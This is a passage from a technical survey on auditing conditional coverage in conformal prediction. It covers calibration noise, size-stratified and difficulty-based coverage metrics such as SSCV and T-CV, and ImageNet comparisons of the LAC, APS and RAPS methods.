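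**Simultaneous intervals.** Zwart's exact guarantee applies to one quantity declared in advance. If readers will look at all 20 intervals, the analyst can give each one 99.75% confidence, so that there is at least a 95% chance that all 20 contain their true values. The interval for 40 covered cases out of 50 then widens to 58.7%–93.5% and no longer excludes 90%. In return, the intervals show how bad each group's coverage might be, which a list of flags does not.

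**Simulation under perfect coverage.** The analyst keeps the real group sizes, draws each group's number of covered cases from a binomial distribution with 90% coverage, and calculates the metric. The analyst repeats this thousands of times to see which values chance alone produces. Sharma and Dutta used this approach to judge the worst of 1,000 classes. The loss of power depends on the metric. For the minimum coverage over 20 groups of 50 cases, simulation gives the same cut-off as Bonferroni. When every group has 90% coverage, at least one group has 12 or more misses in 6% of simulated audits and 13 or more in 2%.

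For CovGap, the 5% cut-off in this example is about 4.3 points. If half of the groups have a true coverage of 95% and half have 85%, CovGap averages 5.5 points and exceeds the cut-off about nine times in ten, whereas Bonferroni flags at least one group only about a quarter of the time. CovGap is better at detecting widespread unevenness because it pools many small departures. It is poor at detecting one bad group. If one of 20 groups has 80% coverage and the rest have 90%, CovGap rises by only about 0.3 points. A high CovGap also doesn't show which groups caused it.

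**Correcting the variance.** Lum and colleagues recommend measuring how much groups differ by their variance, because the bias then has a simple formula. The expected variance of the measured values is the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error. Applied to coverage, with G groups and a mean measured coverage of c̄, their corrected estimate is

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g(\hat c_g-\bar c)^2-\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\frac{\hat c_g(1-\hat c_g)}{n_g}$$

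If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

The bootstrap is a standard way to put an uncertainty interval on this estimate. It resamples the observed cases and recalculates the metric many times. But the data already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds a second layer. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups, averaging 50 cases each, with identical true performance. The nominal 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 repetitions, even with the correction above. When they subtracted both layers of noise, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

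The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. For a classifier predicting income from US census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed across racial and age groups. The doubly corrected intervals were consistent with the same rate for every group.

**Shrinkage.** An analyst can also use the estimated variance to pull noisy group estimates towards the mean:

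$$\tilde c_g=\bar c+\frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+\hat\sigma_g^2}\,(\hat c_g-\bar c)$$

Here σ̂_g is the group's standard error. Suppose true coverage varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 90%, and two groups both have a measured coverage of 78%. If the standard errors are calculated at 90% coverage, a group of 50 cases has a weight of 9/(9 + 18) = 1/3, so its estimate becomes 86%. A group of 400 has a weight of 0.8, so its estimate becomes 80.4%.

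Shrinkage reduces the average error over all groups, so it is useful for ranking them, but it is dangerous as the only safety check. If the small group's true coverage is 78%, its shrunken estimate will average about 86%, making the failure look much milder than it is. Leaving small groups out of the audit is worse because, as Lum and colleagues note, it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

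### Noise from the calibration set

So far the threshold has been treated as fixed, but it comes from a random calibration set, and a different set would have given different coverage. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that "finite samples apply twice", once in calibration and once in testing.

The distribution of this first source of noise is known exactly. As before, the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. If C is the coverage that the resulting rule would have on an unlimited supply of new cases, then

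$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

This is because conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, so we can treat the scores as random draws between 0 and 1. Coverage is then the k-th smallest of n such draws, which has this Beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the result is exact for independent cases whose scores have no ties. With ties, the Beta distribution is a lower bound on coverage.

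The mean coverage is k/(n+1), which is the marginal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, coverage follows Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that nearly half of such predictors have true coverage below 90%, and about one in ten below 86%.

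Setting a separate threshold for each group makes this worse. With 32 calibration cases, as in some of Rafe and Das's groups, there is a 12% chance that true coverage is below 85%. Duchi proves a bound that holds for many groups at once when a regression sets the thresholds, but the bound loosens as a group's share of the calibration data shrinks.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the number of calibration cases needed to keep coverage close to the nominal level. For a nominal level of 90%, staying within 5 percentage points with 90% probability requires 90 cases, and staying within 1 point requires 2,429. If each group has its own threshold, each needs that many cases.

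He also derives the exact distribution of measured coverage on a finite test set, called the beta-binomial, which combines both sources of noise. For a group with its own threshold, n calibration cases and n_g test cases, the variance is approximately

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)$$

With 100 calibration cases and 400 test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 3.3 points, whereas test noise alone would produce only 1.5. Adding test cases does not reduce the variation that comes from the calibration sample.

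The verdict can change from one calibration split to the next. With 400 test cases, the exact test flags a group that has 51 or more misses. If true coverage is exactly 90%, this happens about 4% of the time. But if we draw a new set of 100 calibration cases for each audit, it happens about 20% of the time, even though the method averages just over 90% coverage. Most of these flags are correct that the particular rule under test covers less than 90% of cases, but it would be wrong to conclude that the method does so on average.

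Auditors therefore need to decide whether they are assessing a rule already in use or a method. The binomial test on separate data is appropriate for a rule. For a method, they should repeat the calibration and report the spread, as Chen and Li do. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend comparing average coverage over many repetitions with a simulation that includes both sources of noise, since a clear mismatch probably means the implementation is faulty. But repeated splits of one dataset reuse the same cases, so 20 splits provide less information than 20 fresh datasets.

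When all groups share a threshold, an unlucky calibration set lowers coverage in every group, and several may fail together. To check whether coverage is uneven, the analyst can compare each group's coverage with the overall coverage measured on that split instead of with 90%.

A correction can also protect against bad calibration sets in advance. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues raise the threshold until coverage reaches a chosen minimum with a chosen confidence, and Zwart proposes a similar correction. With 100 calibration cases, the threshold must be the 96th smallest score, instead of the 91st, to give 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage. This raises average coverage to 95% but makes the prediction sets larger. A group with fewer than 29 calibration cases cannot get this guarantee from any finite threshold.

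## Coverage by size of the prediction set

Analysts can also measure coverage separately for prediction sets of different sizes, where size is the number of labels in the set or the length of the interval. Unlike coverage by feature, this doesn't require them to know which attributes to check or to have those attributes on record. They can therefore use it even for images and text, which have no obvious features to split on.

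The analyst divides the possible sizes into ranges, such as one label, two labels, and three or more, and computes the coverage ĉ_j of the test cases whose sets fall in range j. Angelopoulos and Bates define size-stratified coverage (SSC) as the lowest of these figures. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced the idea, take the largest distance from the nominal level in either direction, which they call the size-stratified coverage violation (SSCV):

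$$\text{SSC}=\min_j \hat c_j, \qquad \text{SSCV}=\max_j \big|\hat c_j-(1-\alpha)\big|$$

### Why coverage should be the same at every size

Once the threshold is fixed, the input x determines the prediction set and therefore its size. If p(x) = 1−α at every input, then for any range of sizes S,

$$P\big(Z=1 \,\big|\, |C(X)|\in S\big)=E\big[\,p(X)\,\big|\,|C(X)|\in S\,\big]=1-\alpha.$$

The first step averages p(x) over the inputs whose sets have a size in S, and the second holds because every value in that average is 1−α. So if coverage differs between sizes by more than sampling error can explain, conditional coverage has failed.

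The converse is false, because values can average 90% without each being 90%. In the opening example, LAC gave every case a single label, so SSCV is zero despite 58% coverage on hard cases.

The proof also needs the input alone to determine the size, which is not true of randomised methods. The versions of APS and RAPS that Angelopoulos and colleagues ran on ImageNet draw a random number for each image to decide whether the last label goes in, which brings coverage to exactly 90% instead of slightly above it. In the opening example, randomised APS with the true probabilities would produce these sets:

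| Case | Labels in set | How often | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| Easy | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Hard | 3 | 71% | 86% |
| Hard | 4 | 29% | 100% |

Coverage is 90% for both easy and hard cases, so conditional coverage is perfect. But treating each size as its own stratum gives an SSCV of 90 points, because the empty sets never contain the answer. Putting sizes 0 and 1 in one stratum, and 3 and 4 in another, reduces SSCV to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine empty and single-label sets in their tables. The problem is minor for larger sets if the ranges are wide, since randomisation changes the size by at most one label.

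### Two failures with the same score

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured coverage by set size on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, using the ResNet-152 network and a nominal level of 90%. They varied λ, the weight of the RAPS penalty on labels ranked below fifth. RAPS is the same as APS when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 the penalty is so heavy that no set has more than five labels.

| Labels in set | Images, λ = 0 | Coverage, λ = 0 | Images, λ = 1 | Coverage, λ = 1 |
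|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11,627 | 88% | 10,027 | 93% |
| 2 to 3 | 3,687 | 91% | 3,922 | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,239 | 91% | 6,051 | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 688 | 93% | 0 | – |
| 11 to 100 | 2,207 | 94% | 0 | – |
| 101 to 1,000 | 552 | 97% | 0 | – |

SSCV is 7 points in both cases, but for opposite reasons. Without the penalty, the worst deviation is overcoverage of the largest sets, which make up under 3% of the total. Those sets are unhelpfully long, but they miss the true label less often than the allowed 10%. With the heavy penalty, the worst deviation is undercoverage of the sets with four or five labels, which make up 30% of the total and miss the true label 17% of the time.

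APS's empty and single-label sets fall 2 points short of 90% coverage. With 11,627 images, that shortfall is well beyond chance and amounts to roughly 230 extra misses, compared with about 420 for the four- and five-label sets under λ = 1. SSCV doesn't reflect the 2-point shortfall because the 7-point surplus elsewhere is larger.

The same ambiguity affects published comparisons. Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, repeated the ImageNet experiment on 35,000 images and got almost the same coverage, with 97.2% for the largest APS sets and 83.3% for sets of four to six labels with λ = 1. They also tested their own method, ECP, which treats the network's raw outputs as evidence for each label. With ResNet-152, its SSCV was 7.7 points, against 7.2 for APS, and they describe the two methods' scores as similar. But ECP's coverage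 was 87.4% for sets of two or three labels and 83.3% for sets of four to six. With ECP, nearly half of all images were in undercovered strata, and the worst shortfall was more than three times that of APS.

A one-sided version of the metric removes the ambiguity by counting only shortfalls:

$$\text{SSCV}^{-}=\max_j \,\max\big\{0,\;(1-\alpha)-\hat c_j\big\}$$

This gives 2 points for λ = 0 and 7 for λ = 1. It contains the same information as SSC (88% and 83%), so the idea is hardly new. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025), for example, uses SSC with 15 size strata to compare a new method with APS. But *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) still uses the two-sided form. A method that returns every label for every input gets a perfect score on the one-sided form, so that score needs to appear next to the average set size.

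Combining SSCV and average set size into one score would be a mistake. Karimi and Samavi propose dividing (1 − SSCV) by the average size of the non-empty sets. For ResNet-152, ECP scores 0.52 with 1.8 labels per set, while RAPS scores 0.24 with 3.9 labels per set and an SSCV of only 2.5 points. Set size dominates this score so much that if ECP's SSCV rose to 50 points, ECP would still score higher than RAPS, at about 0.28.

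### APS, RAPS and LAC compared

Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared the SSCV of APS and RAPS on nine ImageNet networks, with λ tuned on separate data to make SSCV small. They used five strata (0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 labels) and took the median of ten trials. The results, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Network | APS, 90% level | RAPS, 90% level | APS, 95% level | RAPS, 95% level |
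|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| VGG-16 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Inception | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| ShuffleNet | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

RAPS has the lower SSCV in all 18 comparisons, and Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that it adapts better to the difficulty of the image. But a lower SSCV doesn't necessarily mean that RAPS leaves fewer images undercovered. Their detailed results for ResNet-152 include a light penalty, λ = 0.001, one of the values they allowed when tuning. Compared with no penalty, it cut coverage of the largest sets from 97% to 90%, but coverage of the empty and single-label sets stayed at 88%. SSCV fell from 7 points to 3, while the one-sided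 version stayed at 2. For this network, the gain seems to come from trimming oversized sets. The trimming is useful, since the average set shrank from 11.2 labels to 7.2, but it doesn't help the images whose true label was missing.

A large SSCV is easier to interpret because only undercoverage can produce it. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so overcoverage is at most α, or 10 points at the 90% level. LAC's SSCV ranged from 13.1 to 21.7 points across the nine networks, so on every network it had a stratum with coverage below 77%, even though its overall coverage was 90%.

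### Strata with too few or too many cases

The method determines how many cases fall in each size stratum, often very unevenly. Jang and Lee (2025) criticise SSCV on these grounds in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*. Coverage estimates are unreliable in strata with few cases, while a stratum that holds most of the cases will have coverage close to the nominal level even if coverage varies widely among those cases.

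*C-Adapter* (2024) gives the extreme case of a small stratum, where only one test case has a set of a certain size. If that set misses the true label, SSCV is 90 points regardless of the other results. The problem is worse with ESCV, a variant from *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) that treats every size as its own stratum. ESCV doesn't require choosing size ranges, but RAPS had an ESCV of 0.9 on some networks, the highest possible value at the 90% level. A value of 0.9 means that sets of some particular size never contained the true label. Without the number of such sets, a reader can't tell whether this was a serious failure or a single missed image.

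*C-Adapter* excludes strata that contain less than 0.5% of the test cases. With 20,000 test images, a stratum can be kept with only 100, which gives a standard error of 3 points at 90% coverage. With 2,000 images, it can be kept with only ten, which is far too few. The rule can also discard the largest sets, where the model is least certain. It is better to keep every stratum, report its count and an exact confidence interval for its coverage, and compare SSCV with its simulated values under perfect coverage.

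A large stratum can hide undercoverage no matter how much data there is. If overall coverage is 90%, a stratum with 90% of the cases must have at least 88.9% coverage, by the lower bound in the opening section. An accurate classifier can easily produce such a stratum, because most of its prediction sets contain one label. If a tenth of the stratum's cases were hard and had 50% coverage, the stratum as a whole could still have 90%.

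An image that is hard for the classifier can also get a small set, because the classifier can be confident and wrong. Grouping by size then puts that image with the easy ones.

### When all sets have the same size

When there is only one stratum, SSCV equals the distance between overall coverage and the nominal level. Conformal calibration keeps that distance small, so SSCV will be close to zero however uneven the coverage is.

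The standard example is regression with the score |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. Calibration gives one threshold q̂, so every interval runs from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂ and has the same width. Braun and colleagues point out that such intervals cannot adapt when some outcomes are noisier than others, and that grouping by size cannot reveal the resulting failures.

Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy 80% of cases and 2.9 for the hard 20%. An interval of ±2.33 covers 98% of the easy cases and 58% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. All the intervals have length 4.66, so SSC is 90% and SSCV is zero. In the survey of medical service use described earlier, everyone's interval also had the same length, so only grouping by race revealed the difference in coverage.

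To check for this problem, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting a histogram of set sizes before any other check of adaptivity. If nearly all the sets have the same size, the analyst needs to group the examples by something other than set size. A wide spread of sizes makes the metric more informative, but as they note, it doesn't show that the hard cases got the large sets.

### Measuring dependence between size and coverage

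Another approach avoids size ranges altogether. By the proof above, conditional coverage makes the coverage indicator Z statistically independent of set size. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, therefore measure how strongly Z depends on the interval length L. Their simpler measure is the absolute value of Pearson's correlation:

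$$R_{\text{corr}}=\left|\frac{\text{Cov}(L,Z)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(L)}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(Z)}}\right|$$

Correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose a third of the intervals have length 1, a third length 2 and a third length 3, with coverage of 85%, 100% and 85%. Average coverage is 90%, and the correlation between length and coverage is zero because the misses among the short and long intervals balance. Size-stratified coverage would reveal the 85% coverage of the short and long intervals.

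Their other measure is the square root of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC measures whether any smooth transformation of L is correlated with any function of Z, and its true value is zero only if L and Z are independent. It would detect the pattern in this example, given enough data.

Neither number is easy to interpret. A correlation that looks negligible can accompany a large difference in coverage between groups. Feldman and colleagues simulated a majority group and a noisier minority group, then trained a network to estimate the ends of 90% intervals, without conformal calibration. The intervals covered 79.6% of the majority and 66.3% of the minority, but the correlation was only 0.105. Both measures also compare coverage only across interval lengths, not with the nominal level, so both would be zero if coverage were 70% at every length.

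Even when overall coverage is correct, a value of zero does not establish conditional coverage, for the same reason that an SSCV of zero does not. Independence requires only that the average of p(x) be the same at every length. Inputs with 98% and 58% coverage can have sets of the same length, and if all lengths are equal, Z must be independent of length. (The correlation is then undefined because its denominator is zero, but Braun and colleagues' software reports 0.) In terms of Duchi's identity, metrics based on size can use only weighting functions that depend on the input only through the size of its set.

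Feldman and colleagues' results on real data suggest that this matters in practice. They added the correlation to the training objective as a penalty, then applied conformal calibration so that overall coverage was about 90%. The correlation fell on all nine datasets. They also measured the difference between overall coverage and coverage in the worst slab of feature space, which shrank on six datasets but grew on three. On data from naval propulsion plants, the correlation fell by 77%, but the worst-slab difference grew by 77% and the average interval became almost three times as long.

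Some of these relative changes are small in absolute terms. On a dataset of protein structures, before conformal calibration, the worst-slab difference rose by 45%, from 1.2 to 1.8 points. Worst-slab coverage is also a noisy metric. Still, once a model has been trained to reduce a metric, a low value is weaker evidence that the model is sound. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee coverage throughout feature space.

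### Is conditional coverage the right goal for accurate classifiers?

Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that conditional coverage is a poor standard when the best possible model would be highly accurate. Suppose each image fully determines its label, so a perfect classifier is always right. To have exactly 90% coverage at each input, the ideal version of APS would have to return the correct label 90% of the time and discard it the other 10%, returning an empty set.

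This can also happen with an imperfect classifier. Whenever a model's accuracy exceeds the nominal level, sets that contain only the top label overcover, and a method can reach that level exactly only by leaving the top label out of some sets. The randomised APS sets in the table above omitted it in 8% of the easy cases. Jang and Lee tested an ImageNet network with 88.5% accuracy, so image classifiers are close to exceeding a 90% level. The practical remedy is to choose a higher level, such as 99%.

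However, the example is an argument against conditional coverage only if coverage must equal 90%. Romano and colleagues define conditional coverage as a coverage probability of at least 1−α at each input, and so do Angelopoulos and Bates. A classifier that always returns only the correct label has 100% coverage at every input, so it meets this definition without discarding anything.

Part of the objection is still correct. When the image determines the label and the sets are not randomised, the coverage p(x) at any single input is either 1 or 0, so coverage of at least 90% at every input means never missing. An imperfect classifier could achieve this only with very large sets, so it is unreasonable to expect it of a method designed to miss 10% of the time. This is a reason to measure coverage over groups of similar images instead, and a method whose sets contain the true label for only 58%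 of blurred photographs still has coverage that is too low for that group.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, namely coverage of at least 1−α at every set size:

$$P\big(Z=1 \,\big|\, |C(X)|\in S\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every range of sizes } S.$$

The perfect classifier with single-label sets meets the requirement. If overall coverage is exactly 90% and no size falls below 90%, coverage must be exactly 90% at every size. Read literally, the requirement rules out any method that ever returns an empty set, since empty sets have zero coverage.

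The requirement that coverage be adequate at every set size is too weak in another respect. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a method that always returns five labels, which may have adequate coverage but does not adapt to the image. With ResNet-152, the five most probable labels include the true one for 94% of ImageNet photographs. Because all the sets have the same size, the method meets the requirement no matter which photographs make up the other 6%.

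## Coverage by difficulty

Set size is a common stand-in for difficulty, as in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), but a hard case can get a small set. Scoring every test case for difficulty and computing coverage at each level is more direct. How to interpret the coverage depends on whether the score uses the true answer.

### Ranking the true label

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by the position of its true label in the network's ranking, from most to least probable. Rank 1 means that the network classified the image correctly. Their results for 20,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-152 and a nominal level of 90%, include the following:

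| Rank of true label | Images | APS coverage | Labels per APS set | RAPS coverage (λ = 1) | LAC coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 95% | 5.2 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 78% | 15.7 | 86% | 81% |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 68% | 31.7 | 64% | 23% |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 63% | 41.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 55% | 57.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 23% | 96.7 | 0% | 0% |

APS gives harder images larger sets, but when images are grouped by rank, its coverage still falls from 95% for the easiest to 23% for the hardest. This seems to contradict the results by set size, where APS coverage rose from 88% for the smallest sets to 97% for the largest. Angelopoulos and colleagues concluded from those figures that APS overcovers hard images and undercovers easy ones, but the results by rank suggest the opposite.

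The two tables disagree because whether a set misses depends largely on the true label's rank. All three methods add labels in order of probability, so a set of k labels contains the true label only if that label ranks k-th or higher. With λ = 1, no RAPS set has more than five labels, so RAPS coverage is zero from rank 6 onwards. A set can miss a top-ranked label only if it is empty, so the 5% of misses in the first row are all empty sets, which APS produces through randomisation. These misses make up more than a third of APS's total.

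### Why a perfect method fails this test

Even a method with exact conditional coverage has low coverage in some bins based on the true answer. In the earlier example from Braun and colleagues, the outcome is standard normal at every input and the interval always runs from −1.64 to 1.64.

If we sort the test cases by their true value and divide them into ten equal bins, the lowest bin holds outcomes below −1.28. Half of these are also below −1.64, so coverage in this bin is 50%. The same is true of the highest bin, while the eight bins between them have 100% coverage. Finer bins make the result look worse:

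| Number of bins | Coverage in the two outer bins | Coverage in the others | CovGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 100% | 12 points |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 16 points |
| 20 | 0% | 100% | 18 points |

More test data would not help, because none of this is sampling noise. The useless rule from the opening section, which returns the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, has 90% coverage in every bin, so the test ranks it above the ideal interval.

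The problem remains when the input helps predict the outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates a forecaster who knows the mean μ of each outcome but not the random variation around it, which has variance 2/3. The means have variance 1/3, so outcomes as a whole follow a standard normal distribution. The correct 90% interval is μ ± 1.34, which has 90% coverage for every μ. But among cases with outcome y, the error Y − μ is normal with mean 2y/3 and variance 2/9, so coverage is 99.6% at y = 0, 51% at y = 2 and 8% at y = 3.

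Lerch and colleagues compared the correct forecast with a deliberately bad one that adds 2.5 to every prediction. The bad forecast's average error was about four times as large overall (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). If we shift the 90% intervals up by 2.5, overall coverage drops from 90% to 8%, while coverage at y = 3 rises from 8% to 96%.

Grouping by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this effect. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends this grouping, noting that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of such events.

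### Equal opportunity of coverage

The fairness criterion from *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, mentioned earlier, also groups people by their true outcome. It requires overall coverage of at least 1−α and, for a protected attribute A,

$$P(Z=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=y) = P(Z=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

To measure departures from this, the paper sorts people into 20 equal bins by outcome, finds the largest difference in coverage between groups in each bin, and averages these differences.

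The motivation comes from a dataset of salaries in which separate thresholds for men and women gave each group 90% coverage overall. Among the tenth of people with the lowest salaries, however, coverage was about 65% for men and 55% for women.

The criterion doesn't require 90% coverage in every bin, so low coverage of extreme outcomes is acceptable if all groups share it. But even an ideal method can fail the criterion. Suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and group is the only feature that helps predict the outcome. The correct 90% intervals run from −0.64 to 2.64 and from −2.64 to 0.64. Among people whose outcome is 2, coverage is 100% in the first group and zero in the second. A coverage gap between men and women on low salaries therefore doesn't prove that either group's intervals are wrong.

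The reverse can also happen. In the paper's simulation of three groups, one group's outcomes were impossible to predict. A method that aligns interval endpoints across groups had an average coverage difference of only 0.2 points within outcome bins, but covered just 71% of the unpredictable group, compared with 94% and 95% of the others. With separate thresholds, coverage was 90% in all three groups, but the average difference within outcome bins was 14.5 points.

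According to a theorem, equal opportunity of coverage and equalized coverage cannot both hold if the outcome is related to both group membership and coverage. This is true when there are only two possible outcomes. A group's overall coverage is then the average of the coverage rates for the two outcomes, weighted by how common each outcome is in the group. Groups with different weights therefore have different overall coverage unless the two rates are equal. With three or more outcomes, the theorem is too strong because both criteria can hold. Suppose coverage in both groups is 50% for low outcomes, 100% for middle ones and 50% for high ones. If one group has 15% low and 5% high outcomes, and the other has 5% low and 15% high, both groups have 90% coverage overall. Such a balance would be a coincidence in real data. The paper recommends equal opportunity of coverage when particular outcomes,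 such as low salaries, matter most to the decision.

### What bins based on the answer can still show

Sometimes the consequences of a miss depend on the outcome. A hospital may want to know how often its intervals missed the true value for patients whose blood pressure turned out to be dangerously high, which it can measure only by grouping patients by outcome. The resulting miss rates show which patients are affected, but they don't test conditional coverage.

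Rank bins are also useful for comparing methods built on the same network, because each bin then contains the same images for every method. At ranks 4 to 6, APS covers 68% of images and LAC only 23%, a difference that comes from how the methods build their sets. APS achieves its higher coverage with larger sets, which average 32 labels in this bin, compared with three for LAC.

If a photograph fully determines its label, the rank the network gives that label is a property of the image, and the 81 images in the last row are a real group with low coverage. But nobody could identify these images without knowing their labels, and we selected them because the network ranked the correct label so low.

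### Measuring difficulty before the answer is known

A difficulty score computed from the input alone avoids these problems. Its bins, like bins of set size, depend only on the input, so coverage further below the target than chance can explain is evidence of a conditional coverage failure.

Jang and Lee propose a score based on how stable the model's prediction is when the input changes slightly. They wanted bins of equal size, which rank cannot provide. A classifier with 80% accuracy gives rank 1 to 80% of images, so most equal-sized bins would contain nothing else. Their procedure has four steps:

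1. Make L copies of each image x, and add random Gaussian noise to each copy.
2. Compare the model's output f on the original with its output on each copy, and average the similarities to get an "ease" score.
3. Sort the test images by ease and divide them into B bins with the same number of images.
4. Compute coverage in each bin and report the largest distance from the nominal level.

If t_l(x) is the l-th noisy copy, the ease score is

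$$E(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{sim}\big(f(x),\,f(t_l(x))\big),$$

where sim is typically cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction. Suppose the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. On one noisy copy they become 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, for a similarity of 0.999. On another the first two labels swap places, for a similarity of 0.537. The ease score is the average, 0.77.

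Jang and Lee call the resulting metric T-CV, for transformation-based coverage violation:

$$\text{T-CV}=\max_{b}\big|\hat c_b-(1-\alpha)\big|$$

The noise is random, but it doesn't depend on the true answer, so the argument above still holds. In a check on four networks of whether the score tracks difficulty, the average rank of the true label in each bin generally fell as ease rose.

### T-CV on ImageNet

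Jang and Lee ran nine networks on ImageNet, using 20,000 photographs for calibration and another 20,000 for testing, and took the median of 100 repetitions. Besides LAC, APS and RAPS, they tested SAPS, a variant of APS that relies mainly on the order of the labels instead of their exact probabilities. The table gives averages over the nine networks at the 90% level. Its last column, calculated from the binomial distribution, gives the T-CV that chance alone would typically produce if every bin had exactly 90% coverage.

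| | LAC | APS | RAPS | SAPS | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-CV, 30 bins of about 667 images | 28.4 points | 5.4 | 14.2 | 13.9 | about 3 |
| T-CV, 50 bins of 400 images | 30.4 points | 6.5 | 15.5 | 14.8 | about 4 |
| T-CV, 100 bins of 200 images | 32.7 points | 7.8 | 17.6 | 16.5 | about 6 |
| Labels per set | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | – |

The methods rank in the same order with 30, 50 or 100 bins. LAC's score of 30.4 is too large to be overcoverage, so coverage in its worst bin averaged about 60%. Much of APS's 6.5 points could be noise, and one network, ResNet-50, raises the average with a score of 14.8. But APS's prediction sets contain about ten times as many labels as LAC's.

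The averages for RAPS also hide a wide range, from 4.5 points on one network to 27.3 on another. Jang and Lee's own method, which sets a separate threshold for each difficulty bin, averaged 4.5 to 5.0. This advantage is to be expected, since calibration and evaluation use the same kind of bins.

On the vision transformer ViT-L-16, stratifying by set size and stratifying by difficulty ranked LAC and APS in opposite orders. LAC had a size-stratified violation (SSCV) of 1.4 points but a T-CV of 46.3 points, which means coverage of about 44% in the worst difficulty bin. LAC's sets averaged 1.05 labels, so nearly all the images were in one size stratum, where the easy ones hid the misses. APS had an SSCV of 10.0 points and a T-CV of 7.5 points, so an analyst who used only SSCV would have strongly preferred LAC.

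The failure was more extreme at an 80% nominal level. Because the same network is 88% accurate, LAC could reach 80% coverage overall while leaving many sets empty. Its sets averaged 0.85 labels, and coverage in the worst bin was 1.5%.

### Whether harder images get larger sets

Jang and Lee's second metric, T-SS, measures how closely set size follows difficulty. For each bin b, they compute the average rank of the true label, r_b, and the average set size, s_b. They then fit a straight line through these points and report the share of variation it explains, with the sign of its slope:

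$$\text{T-SS}=\text{sign}(\text{slope})\times R^2\big(\{r_b\},\{s_b\}\big)$$

A value of 1 means that average set size rises in exact proportion to changes in average rank. With 50 bins and a 90% level, the averages were 0.54 for LAC, 0.64 for APS, 0.62 for RAPS and 0.67 for SAPS. T-SS uses the true labels only to describe the bins, not to form them.

If one group of images is harder on average than another, its adaptive sets should be larger on average. To test T-SS against this property, the researchers ran 1,000 trials. In each trial, they drew 2,000 images and repeatedly compared random groups of 100 to see how often the property held. They also computed T-SS and four existing metrics on the same 2,000 images, then measured how well each metric's values tracked how often the property held across trials.

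They repeated this for 36 combinations of network and method. T-SS had the strongest correlation in 24 and the second strongest in the other 12. Its correlations were between 0.27 and 0.86, while those for SSCV were between −0.20 and 0.14.

The experiment shows that T-SS is a good summary of whether harder images get larger sets. Its strong correlation with this property is unsurprising, because both compare set size with the rank of the true label. SSCV correlates only weakly with the property, but that is no reason to reject it as a coverage metric, because the property doesn't involve coverage. The experiment did not test T-CV.

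A method with a high T-SS can also have serious undercoverage, because its sets can grow steadily with difficulty and still be too small. With ResNet-18, LAC had a T-SS of 0.87 but a T-CV of 19 points. T-SS also tends to fall as classifiers improve. Jang and Lee suggest this is because more bins then have an average rank close to 1, which leaves little variation in rank for set size to follow. They recommend comparing methods only on the same network.

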